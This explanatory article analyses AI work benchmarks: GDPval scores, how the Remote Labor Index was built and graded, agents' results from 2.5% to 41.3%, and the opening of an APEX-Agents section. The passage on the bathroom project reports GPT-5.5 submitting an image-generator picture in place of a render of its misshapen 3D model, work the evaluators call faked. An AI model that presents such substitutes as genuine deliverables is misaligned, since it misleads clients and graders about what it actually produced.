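| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Heavy |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | Extra high |
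| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Extra high |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Extra high |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated |

With GPT-5.2, OpenAI said for the first time that one of its models performed at or above the level of human experts. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), one grader thought an especially good deliverable looked like the work of a professional company with staff, though it still had minor errors. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was still the top score in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham reviewed the benchmark.

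More than half of the 32-point jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1%, while outright wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%. Graders may have found it harder to choose because the models' work had improved, or the grading may have changed in a way that OpenAI didn't describe. OpenAI also gives scores without ties, which rose 24 points, from 37.1% to 61.0%. That is still a large improvement in a few months.

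Ties also raise the win-or-tie rate that counts as human level. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 21% of the comparisons a tie, each would win 39.5% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. A model with that many ties therefore needs a rate of about 60%, not 50%, to equal the professionals. GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9% is about 10 points above that level, compared with 21 points above 50%.

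Part of the increase also comes from the setup. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 did not. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* says that GPT-5.4 ran at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, and this may account for a little of its 12-point lead.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, published on April 23, 2026, has the newest official figures, and the top scores are close. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored a point below GPT-5.4. With only 220 tasks, the choice of tasks alone could shift a score of 85% by up to about five points in either direction. The chance error is probably smaller when two models do the same tasks, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence that one is better at professional work.

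OpenAI builds GDPval and also trains models that are tested on it. In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the model's GDPval score, and that the score rose. The company has very likely used similar methods on later models. The higher scores reflect real progress if such training teaches a model to make better spreadsheets in general, but they mean less if it mostly teaches the model what GDPval's graders like. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 80.3% is some evidence for real progress, since a competitor trained that model.

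### Tasks that go out of date

More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and many of them depend on the live web. Brand and Burnham extracted the links from all the public tasks and tested them automatically. In February 2026, two tasks relied on pages that were no longer accessible, and the number has probably grown since. The test only checked whether pages loaded, so it would have missed pages that still existed but no longer contained the necessary information.

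About 5% of the public tasks, or roughly 11, have the opposite problem, because they are set in a period that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as though that period were still in the future. A model doing the task today can look up what happened, whereas the professional who wrote the reference deliverable presumably had to forecast it.

Missing pages make tasks harder and hindsight makes them easier, so the two problems partly offset each other. Neither affects enough tasks to explain the rise since 2025, but they made the test slightly different for a model tested in 2026 than it was for GPT-5.

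### Whether OpenAI has replaced GDPval

OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting the score without formally retiring the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) doesn't include a win-or-tie rate, but gives results on Agents' Last Exam and on GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis and graded by an AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) includes Agents' Last Exam but neither version of GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* commented on the omission.

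OpenAI hasn't given a reason. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a score of 85% leaves little room to show that a new model is better than the last. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated the second problem and suggested replacing the professionals' deliverables with the work of increasingly strong models, so that the baseline would keep getting harder to beat. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from such comparisons.

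In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised to expand the benchmark with more occupations, tasks that take several drafts, and requests that the worker first has to clarify. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have released a second version, and the public tasks are still the original 220.

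## How the Remote Labor Index turned past client projects into test items

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, whereas professionals wrote new tasks for GDPval. The freelancers sold copies of their finished work, along with the client's request and the files the client had supplied.

A finished freelance project may be unsuitable as a test item because it depends on emails that nobody kept, contains a client's secrets, or needs software that graders don't have. The Remote Labor Index edited some projects to fix such problems and excluded others, and both steps affect what its score measures.

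### From 64 job categories to 240 projects

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. They report 43 remaining categories in the main text and 45 in an appendix, but the appendix lists 18 exclusions, which would leave 46. They then posted a job on Upwork for each remaining category, asking for samples of past work.

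The 358 freelancers recruited for the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 jobs and 2,341 hours of work on Upwork. Brand and Burnham give 2,000 hours as the minimum, but the Remote Labor Index paper reports only the average, so some of the freelancers had probably worked fewer than 2,000 hours.

The builders paid between $15 and $200 for each past project, averaging $41. At that rate, the 550 projects they collected cost about $22,500, roughly the price of the most expensive project in the final index.

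The low pay may have affected quality. A freelancer who gets $41 for an old job has little reason to reconstruct exactly what the client asked for. Brand and Burnham's concern about poorly paid task writers applies here too, although they thought the public examples looked reasonable.

Freelancers also chose which jobs to offer. They probably favored jobs that had gone well and had a clear request over ones where the client kept changing their mind. If so, the projects are tidier than ordinary freelance work.

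Of the 550 projects, 207 passed review. To cover less common kinds of digital work, the builders added seven projects by commissioning custom work and hiring freelancers in fields outside Upwork's categories. They found another 33 online and asked their creators for permission, a price and a completion time.

The three numbers add up to 247, not 240. The total would be 240 if the seven were part of the 33, but Mazeika and colleagues don't say so. Either way, Upwork freelancers supplied roughly 85% of the index.

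### The earbuds project

One of the ten public projects is for a company with a new earbud design. Its brief, like every brief in the index, has a description of the work, a list of the material provided and a list of deliverables. The client wants five short marketing animations and names four features to show: the silicone tips, a stem that can be swapped to replace the battery, the charging case, and the left and right markings.

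The agent receives five images. Three show the earbuds from the front, back and top, one shows how to replace the battery, and one shows the case. It must deliver five video clips and 3D models of the earbuds and the case. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the job, about twice the index's average.

The brief leaves the worker to infer the earbuds' 3D shape from flat pictures and to keep the earbuds consistent across all five clips and the 3D model. The client lists four features but wants five clips, so the worker also has to decide what the extra clip will show, and an agent can't ask the client about it as a freelancer could.

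The Washington Post (2026) reported that none of the AI systems in the original study produced acceptable work on this project. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, did not deliver a 3D model, and the earbuds in its video clips looked different from one clip to the next.

### What the builders changed

The freelancer who did each job also supplied its brief and input files. These probably contain enough information to do the job, but the freelancer supplied them knowing how it had turned out. The builders kept the client's wording where they could and asked freelancers for anything missing. A brief could therefore include details that the client and freelancer settled halfway through the job, as if the client had known them from the start.

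The brief for the public apartment project requires the worker to draw six furniture layouts, pick one as final, and draw detailed plans for it, including lighting and electrical plans. In an ordinary commission, the client would probably choose the layout. Here the agent can't fail by developing a layout the client dislikes, but it also gets no client feedback on the first drafts.

To protect clients' privacy, the builders blurred faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They also converted files that their web viewer couldn't open and asked freelancers for better copies of low-quality images.

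Some freelancers had delivered more than the final brief requires, so the builders told evaluators to ignore the extras. Fewer than 20 projects have special notes for evaluators.

Brand and Burnham suspect that removing confidential information tends to simplify a project's data. A fake company name probably changes little in an earbud animation. Simplifying the data for a contract or a financial analysis is likely to matter more, because the awkward details may be the hardest part of the work.

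The builders aimed for projects that need no outside information, but at least one public project depends on the web. In that project, the agent must arrange the song "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, and it gets a link to a YouTube video instead of an audio file. If the video disappears, the agent will have to find the song elsewhere.

### Reported hours and prices

The price of a project is usually what the freelancer earned for it, or otherwise the professional's estimate of a fair price for doing the work again. Professionals reported the prices and hours themselves, and when they gave a range, the builders used the midpoint.

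Mazeika and colleagues report an average project price of $632.60 and a total of $143,991. Dividing that total by all 240 projects gives only about $600, because 5% of the projects have no price. Dividing by the other 228 gives about $632. The 12 projects without a price count towards the automation rate but not towards an agent's dollar earnings.

More projects lack a completion time, so the average of 28.9 hours covers only 84% of the index, or about 200 projects. These total roughly 5,800 hours, slightly less than the "over 6,000" hours that Mazeika and colleagues report for the whole index.

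The most expensive project cost $22,500, which is almost 16% of the total value. An agent that completed only that project would have earned 13 times as much as the best agent in the original study.

Longer projects generally cost more, with a correlation of 0.785 between log hours and log price. Brand and Burnham take this as a sign that the reported times are fairly realistic. But it is weak evidence, because the same person usually supplied both numbers and may have calculated one from the other. The pattern also has clear exceptions, such as the apartment project, which took 22 hours and was the most expensive in the public set, although the earbuds project took almost three times as long.

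Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. Most of the projects with a known date are from the past five years, so the same work would probably cost somewhat more today.

### How the exclusion rules affect the score

The table shows how each rule probably changes the automation rate, compared with an index that kept the excluded work. These effects are inferences, because Mazeika and colleagues did not test agents on that work.

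| Rule | Example of excluded work | Likely effect on the automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No physical labor | Local photography | None, if the aim is to measure remote work |
| No open-ended jobs | Long-term contractor roles | Raises it |
| No teamwork | Project management | Raises it |
| No client contact | Tutoring | Unclear |
| No live client systems | Testing a client's website | Unclear |
| No scraping without permission | Collecting data from sites that ban bots | Lowers it slightly |
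| Nothing that takes time to judge | Improving a site's search ranking | Unclear |
| Nothing a web viewer can't show | Desktop software | Lowers it |
| No content writing or related work | Articles and advertising copy | Lowers it |
| Little legal work, to protect personal data | Immigration law | Probably lowers it |

The index excludes open-ended jobs and teamwork, which makes the test easier. Each project starts afresh and ends with a single delivery, whereas someone who keeps a shop's accounts for a year has to remember what the owner said months ago. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the index, told The Washington Post that AI systems couldn't remember feedback over days and weeks.

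The effect of excluding client contact is harder to judge. Some of the excluded jobs, such as customer service, consist mostly of conversation, which chatbots may handle well. In other jobs, the worker has to find out what a vague client wants. Agents tested on the index don't face that problem, but they also can't ask for help or get comments on a draft.

The rule against work on live systems also has mixed effects. It leaves out finding faults in a client's website, which agents may be good at, but it also leaves out work on running sites, where a mistake could cause real damage. The index excludes search ranking projects because graders would have to wait to see whether the site moved up.

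The web-viewer rule probably lowers AI agents' scores because it excludes desktop programs and back-end development (code that runs on a server), and coding is one of the things agents do best.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do much of it, and this lowers the score more directly. They also excluded business writing and advertising copy. Leaving out work that AI can already do makes sense for comparing models, because a project that every model completes doesn't help rank them. But it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

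Even a small amount of easy work could have changed the first results considerably. Suppose that writing had made up 10% of the index and that the best agent had completed half of it acceptably. Its automation rate would then have been:

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.25%

These shares are invented, but they show how much a low score can depend on which work the builders exclude.

If a project was in an eligible category, the builders did not remove it on the grounds that AI could do it. APEX-Agents and *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, by contrast, adjusted or selected individual tasks to be difficult for models.

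### How well the index represents freelance work

To check whether the projects were typical in length, Mazeika and colleagues compared them with 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers. The average completion time was about the same in both groups, at 28.9 hours for the index. A few very long projects, up to 450 hours, raise the index's average well above its median of 11.5 hours. Averages of such uneven data are imprecise, especially with only 60 freelancers in the comparison.

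The match in pay seems to be worse. The freelancers who supplied projects had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over an average of 89 jobs, or about $260 per job, which is less than half the index's average price. They averaged about 26 hours per job, close to the index's average, so longer projects don't explain the difference. Freelancers may have offered their better-paid jobs, or the projects from outside Upwork and the estimated prices may have raised the index's average price.

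The mix of work is a bigger problem. The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development. Music composition makes up about 6% of the index. All five of Upwork's IT and networking categories passed the first filter, but none of them appears in the final list, and neither does bookkeeping. Perhaps the records and systems involved were too confidential to share.

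Mazeika and colleagues say the final index covers 23 categories, but their list has only 22 names. Two of those names, for graphic design and presentation design, belong to a single Upwork category.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the Remote Labor Index reflects the variety of freelance work better than earlier benchmarks do. They had a language model sort each benchmark's project briefs into software, research and writing, or other work. For Upwork, they sorted the names of its 64 categories, not actual jobs. Chemical engineering therefore counts as much as web development, no matter how many more people hire web developers. They acknowledge that counting jobs would shift the mix towards software.

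That shift could be large. Only 12 of the 64 categories (19%) are in Upwork's group for web, mobile and software development. By contrast, Oxford Internet Institute's *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work* describes a report by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, in which software and technology made up 39% of online freelance work in 2018 and 45% in 2020.

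Those figures are old and may be based on a broader definition of software work than Upwork's. But if software still makes up a similar share, the index probably contains too little of it, and its automation rate is lower than it would be on a representative sample of jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues call the index "highly representative" of remote knowledge work, which seems too strong. It represents self-contained design and media projects well, but freelance work as a whole less well.

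The format is more realistic. Scale AI chose freelance work partly because the projects are self-contained, with a clear brief, price and deliverable. Brand and Burnham agree that a tidy set of instructions and files is more typical of freelance work than of office work, which involves many systems and unrelated files.

Mazeika and colleagues preferred Upwork's categories to O*NET's partly because some O*NET activities are too generic. O*NET also describes the ongoing responsibilities of people in long-term occupations, while clients on Upwork order specific pieces of work.

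Upwork's categories are also broad. Audio and music production, for example, includes both separating vocals from a recording and composing original music. But they at least correspond to things clients buy.

### Whether freelancers had the right to sell the work

Mazeika and colleagues accepted a project only if the freelancer confirmed that they had the right to sell it. Under Upwork's default terms, many freelancers would not have that right without the client's permission. According to an Upwork help page, once a client has paid in full, the freelancer keeps no rights to use the work, except for background technology that the freelancer identified in advance.

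The default terms also require both sides to keep project information confidential. The freelancer must return or destroy the client's materials when the job ends, or earlier if the client asks. A freelancer who followed those terms might no longer have the input files that the index needed.

Mazeika and colleagues describe getting confirmation from freelancers but do not mention getting it from the freelancers' clients. Removing a client's name protects the client's privacy but does not change who owns the work. Clients and freelancers can agree on different terms, though, and some clients may have given permission later.

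Client consent matters most for the public projects, because the Center for AI Safety's *rli-public-set* includes the briefs, the input files and the freelancers' finished work, all under a license that lets anyone copy and reuse them. A client who never agreed to this could find work they paid for available as a free download.

Other AI developers face the same problem when they collect real work. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, OpenAI has asked contractors to upload work from real jobs. It tells them to remove confidential and personal information first, and points them to a ChatGPT tool that can help. This leaves contractors to decide what counts as confidential, although their employers or clients may have stricter views. OpenAI also accepts realistic invented examples, which avoid the problem but lose some of the benefit of real work.

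SWE-Lancer largely avoided these questions by using public code, which brought its own risk of leaked answers.

### Whether the answers are already online

The Remote Labor Index is better protected against leaked answers because 230 of its 240 projects are private. Mazeika and colleagues say none of the project descriptions can be found through a web search. For some of the less common projects, the finished work exists online, but not as a complete set of files that an agent could download and submit.

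The builders also block agents from visiting certain websites. Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may have copies of the same material, but they expect the overall effect on scores to be small.

Freelancers' portfolios are another possible source, because Upwork lets freelancers display past work on their profiles. It tells the client when someone edits an item linked to their contract. A picture of the result would help an agent only a little with the earbuds project, because the agent would still have to build and animate the model, but it would help more with a logo or an advertisement, where the picture is most of the deliverable.

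Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the private projects, because the developer receives the brief and the input files. The Center for AI Safety has also tried using an AI model as a judge, which exposed the freelancers' finished work as well. This exposure would affect later scores only if a company trained its models on the material.

The ten public projects are a more obvious risk, and they seem to count towards the published scores. Mazeika and colleagues write that they use only the 230 private projects for quantitative evaluation, and Scale Labs says the same about its leaderboard, but the scores fit a total of 240. For example, Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% matches 20 projects out of 240, while no whole number out of 230 gives that percentage.

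If all 240 projects count toward the score, a model that had memorized the public answers could gain up to 4.2 percentage points. That is more than the best agent scored when the index came out, and about a quarter of Fable 5's 15.8% in July 2026. Fable 5's failure on the apartment project is some evidence that it hadn't memorized the answers, since anyone can download the freelancer's finished plans.

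## How AI agents have scored on the Remote Labor Index

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of its projects to an acceptable standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the newest figures, with a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026. The models improved a great deal, but by July 2026 the agents were also getting more time, more money and better software, so the rise doesn't reflect better models alone.

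### How evaluators grade a project

Three evaluators score each project from 1 (not acceptable) to 3 (better than the freelancer's work), and the majority decides. Each evaluator also writes down the reason for their score.

To judge work as a reasonable client would, evaluators have to set aside their own taste. Someone who dislikes the green in a logo can still see that a client would accept the logo.

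Evaluators use the freelancer's work as the standard, including its flaws. If the freelancer's floor plan lacks a minor label, they don't mark the agent down for leaving out the same label. Mazeika and colleagues call this the "zone of acceptable error". It keeps evaluators from holding agents to a higher standard than the freelancer met.

The scale has no clear score for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still good enough for a client to accept. A 1 means a client would reject the work, and a 2 means it matches the freelancer's version. Mazeika and colleagues treat client acceptance as the central question, which suggests a 2, but a strict evaluator could reasonably give a 1. This hardly mattered when most deliverables were plainly broken, but many are now close to professional quality.

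Evaluators also learn to look for faults that are common in AI work, such as garbled text in pictures, objects that change appearance from file to file, and pixel images where the brief asks for vector graphics, which stay sharp when enlarged.

Each evaluator has up to 20 minutes per project, and the average in 2025 was 11.4 minutes. Evaluators can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, so rejecting an empty file takes seconds. They have to look at everything in a deliverable before accepting it, so grading gets slower and more expensive as agents improve.

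For the first results, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Judging by the scores, there were only about 27 accepted deliverables across all the agents tested, while Fable 5.2 alone would have 99.

A recheck of rejected work covered a sample of only 50 projects and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. If the first scores were off, they were therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

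### Elo scores, dollars earned and autoflation

For the Elo scores, evaluators compare two agents' versions of the same project, using the freelancer's work as a reference. They judge which version is closer to something a client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. If either version fails the project, only the first judgment counts, so a beautiful video with half its scenes missing can lose to a plain but complete one. If both succeed, the second judgment decides.

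The Elo ratings combine comparisons between agents with comparisons against freelancers. Manus, the best agent in the first results, was rated 509, while the freelancers were rated 1,000. By the Elo formula, graders should prefer Manus's work to the freelancer's about 6% of the time, but its automation rate was only 2.5%. A single rating has to fit all of an agent's comparisons, so it can't match each one exactly. Elo scores are useful for ranking agents, but the automation rate is a better guide to how often their work is usable.

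Dollars earned, as in SWE-Lancer, is the total price of the projects an agent completed.

Autoflation measures how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the buyer uses AI wherever it does acceptable work for less:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each project) / (sum of the human cost of each project)

Suppose freelancers charge $200, $600 and $1,000 for three projects, and an agent completes only the first, at a cost of $2. The buyer still needs freelancers for the other two and pays $2 + $600 + $1,000 = $1,602 instead of $1,800:

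autoflation = 1 − 1,602 / 1,800 = 11%

The agent completed one project in three, so its automation rate is 33%. If it had instead completed only the $1,000 project, at a cost of $2, its automation rate would still be 33%, but autoflation would be 55%.

Scale Labs defines a similar measure, cost savings, as the average percentage saved per project. In the first example, the buyer saves 99% on one project and nothing on the others, so the average is 33%. This is three times the autoflation figure because autoflation gives expensive projects more weight.

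The autoflation figure also pools the results of all the agents tested, so a new agent with a low automation rate can raise the figure by completing one expensive project that no earlier agent could.

The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects AI could do. This made little difference in 2025, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average, but it could matter much more with the budgets of July 2026, when Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. Attempting all 240 projects at that limit would cost $36,000. The projects it completed successfully would be worth about $23,000 if their prices were typical.

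The actual cost was probably much lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that few projects would reach it. But a buyer would also have to pay someone to check each result, and autoflation leaves out that cost too.

### The first results in October 2025

The table shows the first results. The numbers of completed projects are the whole numbers out of 240 that match the published percentages.

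| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

Manus earned 1.2% of the $143,991 available, about half its automation rate. The six projects it completed averaged about $290, and every other agent's successes also averaged less than $300. These averages are well below the index's average price of $632, but most are not far from its median of $200. The agents completed some ordinary jobs but failed the few very expensive ones that make up much of the total value.

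The agents succeeded on so few projects that their ranking means little. A rough 95% interval for 6 successes in 240 projects runs from 1% to 5%, which includes the scores of four of the other five agents. ChatGPT agent ranked fifth by automation rate but third by Elo score, which also compares failed work.

Manus produced most of its work in June 2025, so its score was about four months old when the paper came out.

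### Why agents failed, and what they could do

To find out why agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators wrote in about 400 evaluations. The percentages for these groups add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
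| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between 3D views |

Many of these faults, such as a video being only 8 seconds long, are obvious even to a client with no training in animation. Mazeika and colleagues think agents often failed because they couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites. An agent can write the code for a game without being able to play it well enough to notice what is wrong. Some of the web games worked, but their graphics fell short of professional standards.

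The successes included several audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from accompaniment, and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music. Agents also did well at making logos and advertisements, writing reports, and collecting data from the web. Manus, for example, completed a pair of Halloween-themed Facebook ads that had to include the client's recipe photos and a coupon code, and Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive web visualization.

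The agent could complete most of these jobs by writing text or code, or by using an image generator. The index contains much more video, 3D modeling and architecture work, where an agent has to make many parts fit together and see whether they do.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The next table shows how scores have risen since then. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, so the last column adds rough 95% intervals. These intervals assume the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, and they don't account for grading mistakes.

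| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects completed | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14% to 23% |
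| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16% to 26% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17% to 27% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

Progress was slow at first. Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, and Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, reached 4.17%. Opus 4.6 completed only four more projects than Manus had, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer models didn't always do better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind much older systems.

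Fable 5's result in July 2026 was the first improvement over Manus that was clearly not due to chance. The lowest plausible value for its score is more than twice the highest plausible value for Manus. The smaller gaps in the table are less certain, such as the five projects between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and the one project between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

The November scores come from Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. It ran at "high" effort, which appears not to be its top setting, while the other models ran at their highest, so a higher setting might have raised its score further. Anthropic lists no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

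Anthropic's product page doesn't state the time limit, budget or graders for the November scores, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. All four percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, which suggests that the models attempted the full index. Since 230 of the projects are private, Anthropic probably needed help from the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI. Scale Labs runs the human grading and invites developers to contact it to have a model evaluated.

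Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the top score has doubled about every three months. This is consistent with the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in roughly 13 months. But Hinchcliffe warns against extending the trend, since the score can't go above 100%. From 41.3%, it can double only once more. The trend also mixes results from different test setups.

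### Why Fable 5 has two scores

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now give Fable 5's score as 15.8%, but articles from July 2026 gave it as 16.1%. The Decoder reported that the earlier figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before testing was finished.

The model probably completed 35 of the 218 projects, which gives a score of 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, which is the worst case that The Decoder gave. If it had completed all 22, its score would have been 23.8%.

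*AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The partial score was therefore probably close to the final one.

Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, whose current score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. If none of the earlier grades changed, the model completed 3 of the remaining 22 projects, or about 14%. The 15.8% score is more useful than the earlier one because it covers the same 240 projects as the other models' scores.

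### Better models or a better setup

Between the first results and those of July 2026, the test setup changed in almost every respect.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default in Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Graphics processor | None mentioned | One Nvidia A100 when a project needs it |
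| Scaffold | Scale AI's own, the open-source OpenHands, or the product's own | Claude Code or Codex, with added tools for using a desktop |
| Checking of drafts | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

Some of these changes matter most for visual work. A graphics processor speeds up 3D rendering and video encoding. An agent that has to model a pair of earbuds and render five animations could easily use up an hour, leaving no time to fix mistakes.

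The higher spending cap probably mattered less by itself, because agents in the first tests spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. Most must have stopped for another reason, perhaps because they treated the work as finished or ran out of time.

The critic agent keeps the other agents spending, because they revise their work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that the critic improves results, but it doesn't give scores with and without the critic.

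It also reports no rerun of an older model in the new setup, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase came from the models. For example, if the new tools had raised Opus 4.6 from 4% to 8%, the setup could account for the whole gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

The first paper compared two scaffolds for GPT-5. The model completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a desktop by clicking and typing. Mazeika and colleagues thought that models could not yet take full advantage of a desktop, but a difference of two projects could also be chance.

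The July scores suggest that the model matters more than the setup. GPT-5.5 had more time, a critic and better software than Opus 4.6 had in Claude Cowork, but it completed only five more projects. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8 when both ran in Claude Code. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, mainly because each token (the unit of text by which developers charge) cost more, so most of that gap probably comes from the model.

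Scale Labs still lists the old $30 cap in its method description, on the same page as the July scores, which could easily mislead readers into assuming that every model had the same budget.

The cause of the jump in November is less clear. Fable 5.1 completed 43 projects and Fable 5.2 completed 99, but Anthropic may not have tested them the same way. Fable 5.2's other results suggest that the model itself got much better at visual work. The score rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test with simulated robots. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing physical objects and things on screens.

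Its gain on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, was much smaller, from 61.5% to 66.1%. Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo score there than Fable 5.2, although it completed only about half as many Remote Labor Index projects. These differences fit the index's emphasis on design and media.

But better vision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on Chartography, almost as high as Fable 5.2, and completed only half as many projects. To make a good animation or 3D model, an agent has to see what is wrong with the current draft, be able to fix it in the right program, and keep going through many rounds of revision.

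### A tree-care advertisement and a bathroom

One project, a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company with a recorded voice-over, shows how much the agents' work had improved by July 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what appears to be the same project in the first results. The Center for AI Safety says the newer models' animations move more smoothly and follow the audio better, but it still did not consider Fable 5's version acceptable as finished work.

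The other is the apartment project, where the client also wants three designs for the existing bathroom. Each design must include a 3D model and at least three renders, which are realistic pictures of the room made from the model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

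Rendering software and image generators can produce similar-looking pictures, but only the rendered ones are useful for planning a room. Rendering software calculates the picture from the 3D model, so the walls, toilet and sink appear where the model places them. If the model's measurements are right, the picture shows a bathroom that fits. An image generator produces a plausible picture, but the sink may be where the real room has no space for it, and several generated views may not show the same bathroom.

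Agents are generally allowed to use image generators. In the first tests, some were instructed to use one whenever a project called for it, and doing so is sensible for a Facebook ad. The Center for AI Safety calls GPT-5.5's bathroom render faked because GPT-5.5 used a generated picture in place of a render of the 3D model. The Center doesn't report whether GPT-5.5 disclosed how it made the picture. If GPT-5.5 did, the client wasn't misled, though the work was still poor.

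An evaluator has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture to catch the substitution, which is also hard for an AI judge. A client who looked only at the pictures might well approve the design and then learn from the builder that it doesn't match the plans.

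## APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, which score work against rubrics and checks

In APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, experts write down in advance what a correct result must contain, and a model or script then checks the agent's work against those requirements. The Remote Labor Index instead requires people to open each deliverable and compare it with a freelancer's.

The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 24% in January 2026 to 84% in November. On Agents' Last Exam, the top pass rate rose from 24% in June to about 46%. The tasks in both benchmarks changed over these periods, so neither rise comes from better models alone.

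### Worlds full of irrelevant files

To build APEX-Agents, Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out whole projects for five to ten days. They took roles such as partner and analyst, and one expert played the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks each team produced became a "world" for agents to work in. *APEX-Agents* describes 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each. The experts wrote 480 tasks based on these files, 160 for each profession. Agents can't search the web.

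Most of the files in a world are irrelevant to any given task. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The files cover the breach and the GDPR, but also an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU. Some worlds also contain duplicate files and half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham couldn't say how realistic this clutter is. By contrast, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the files it needs.

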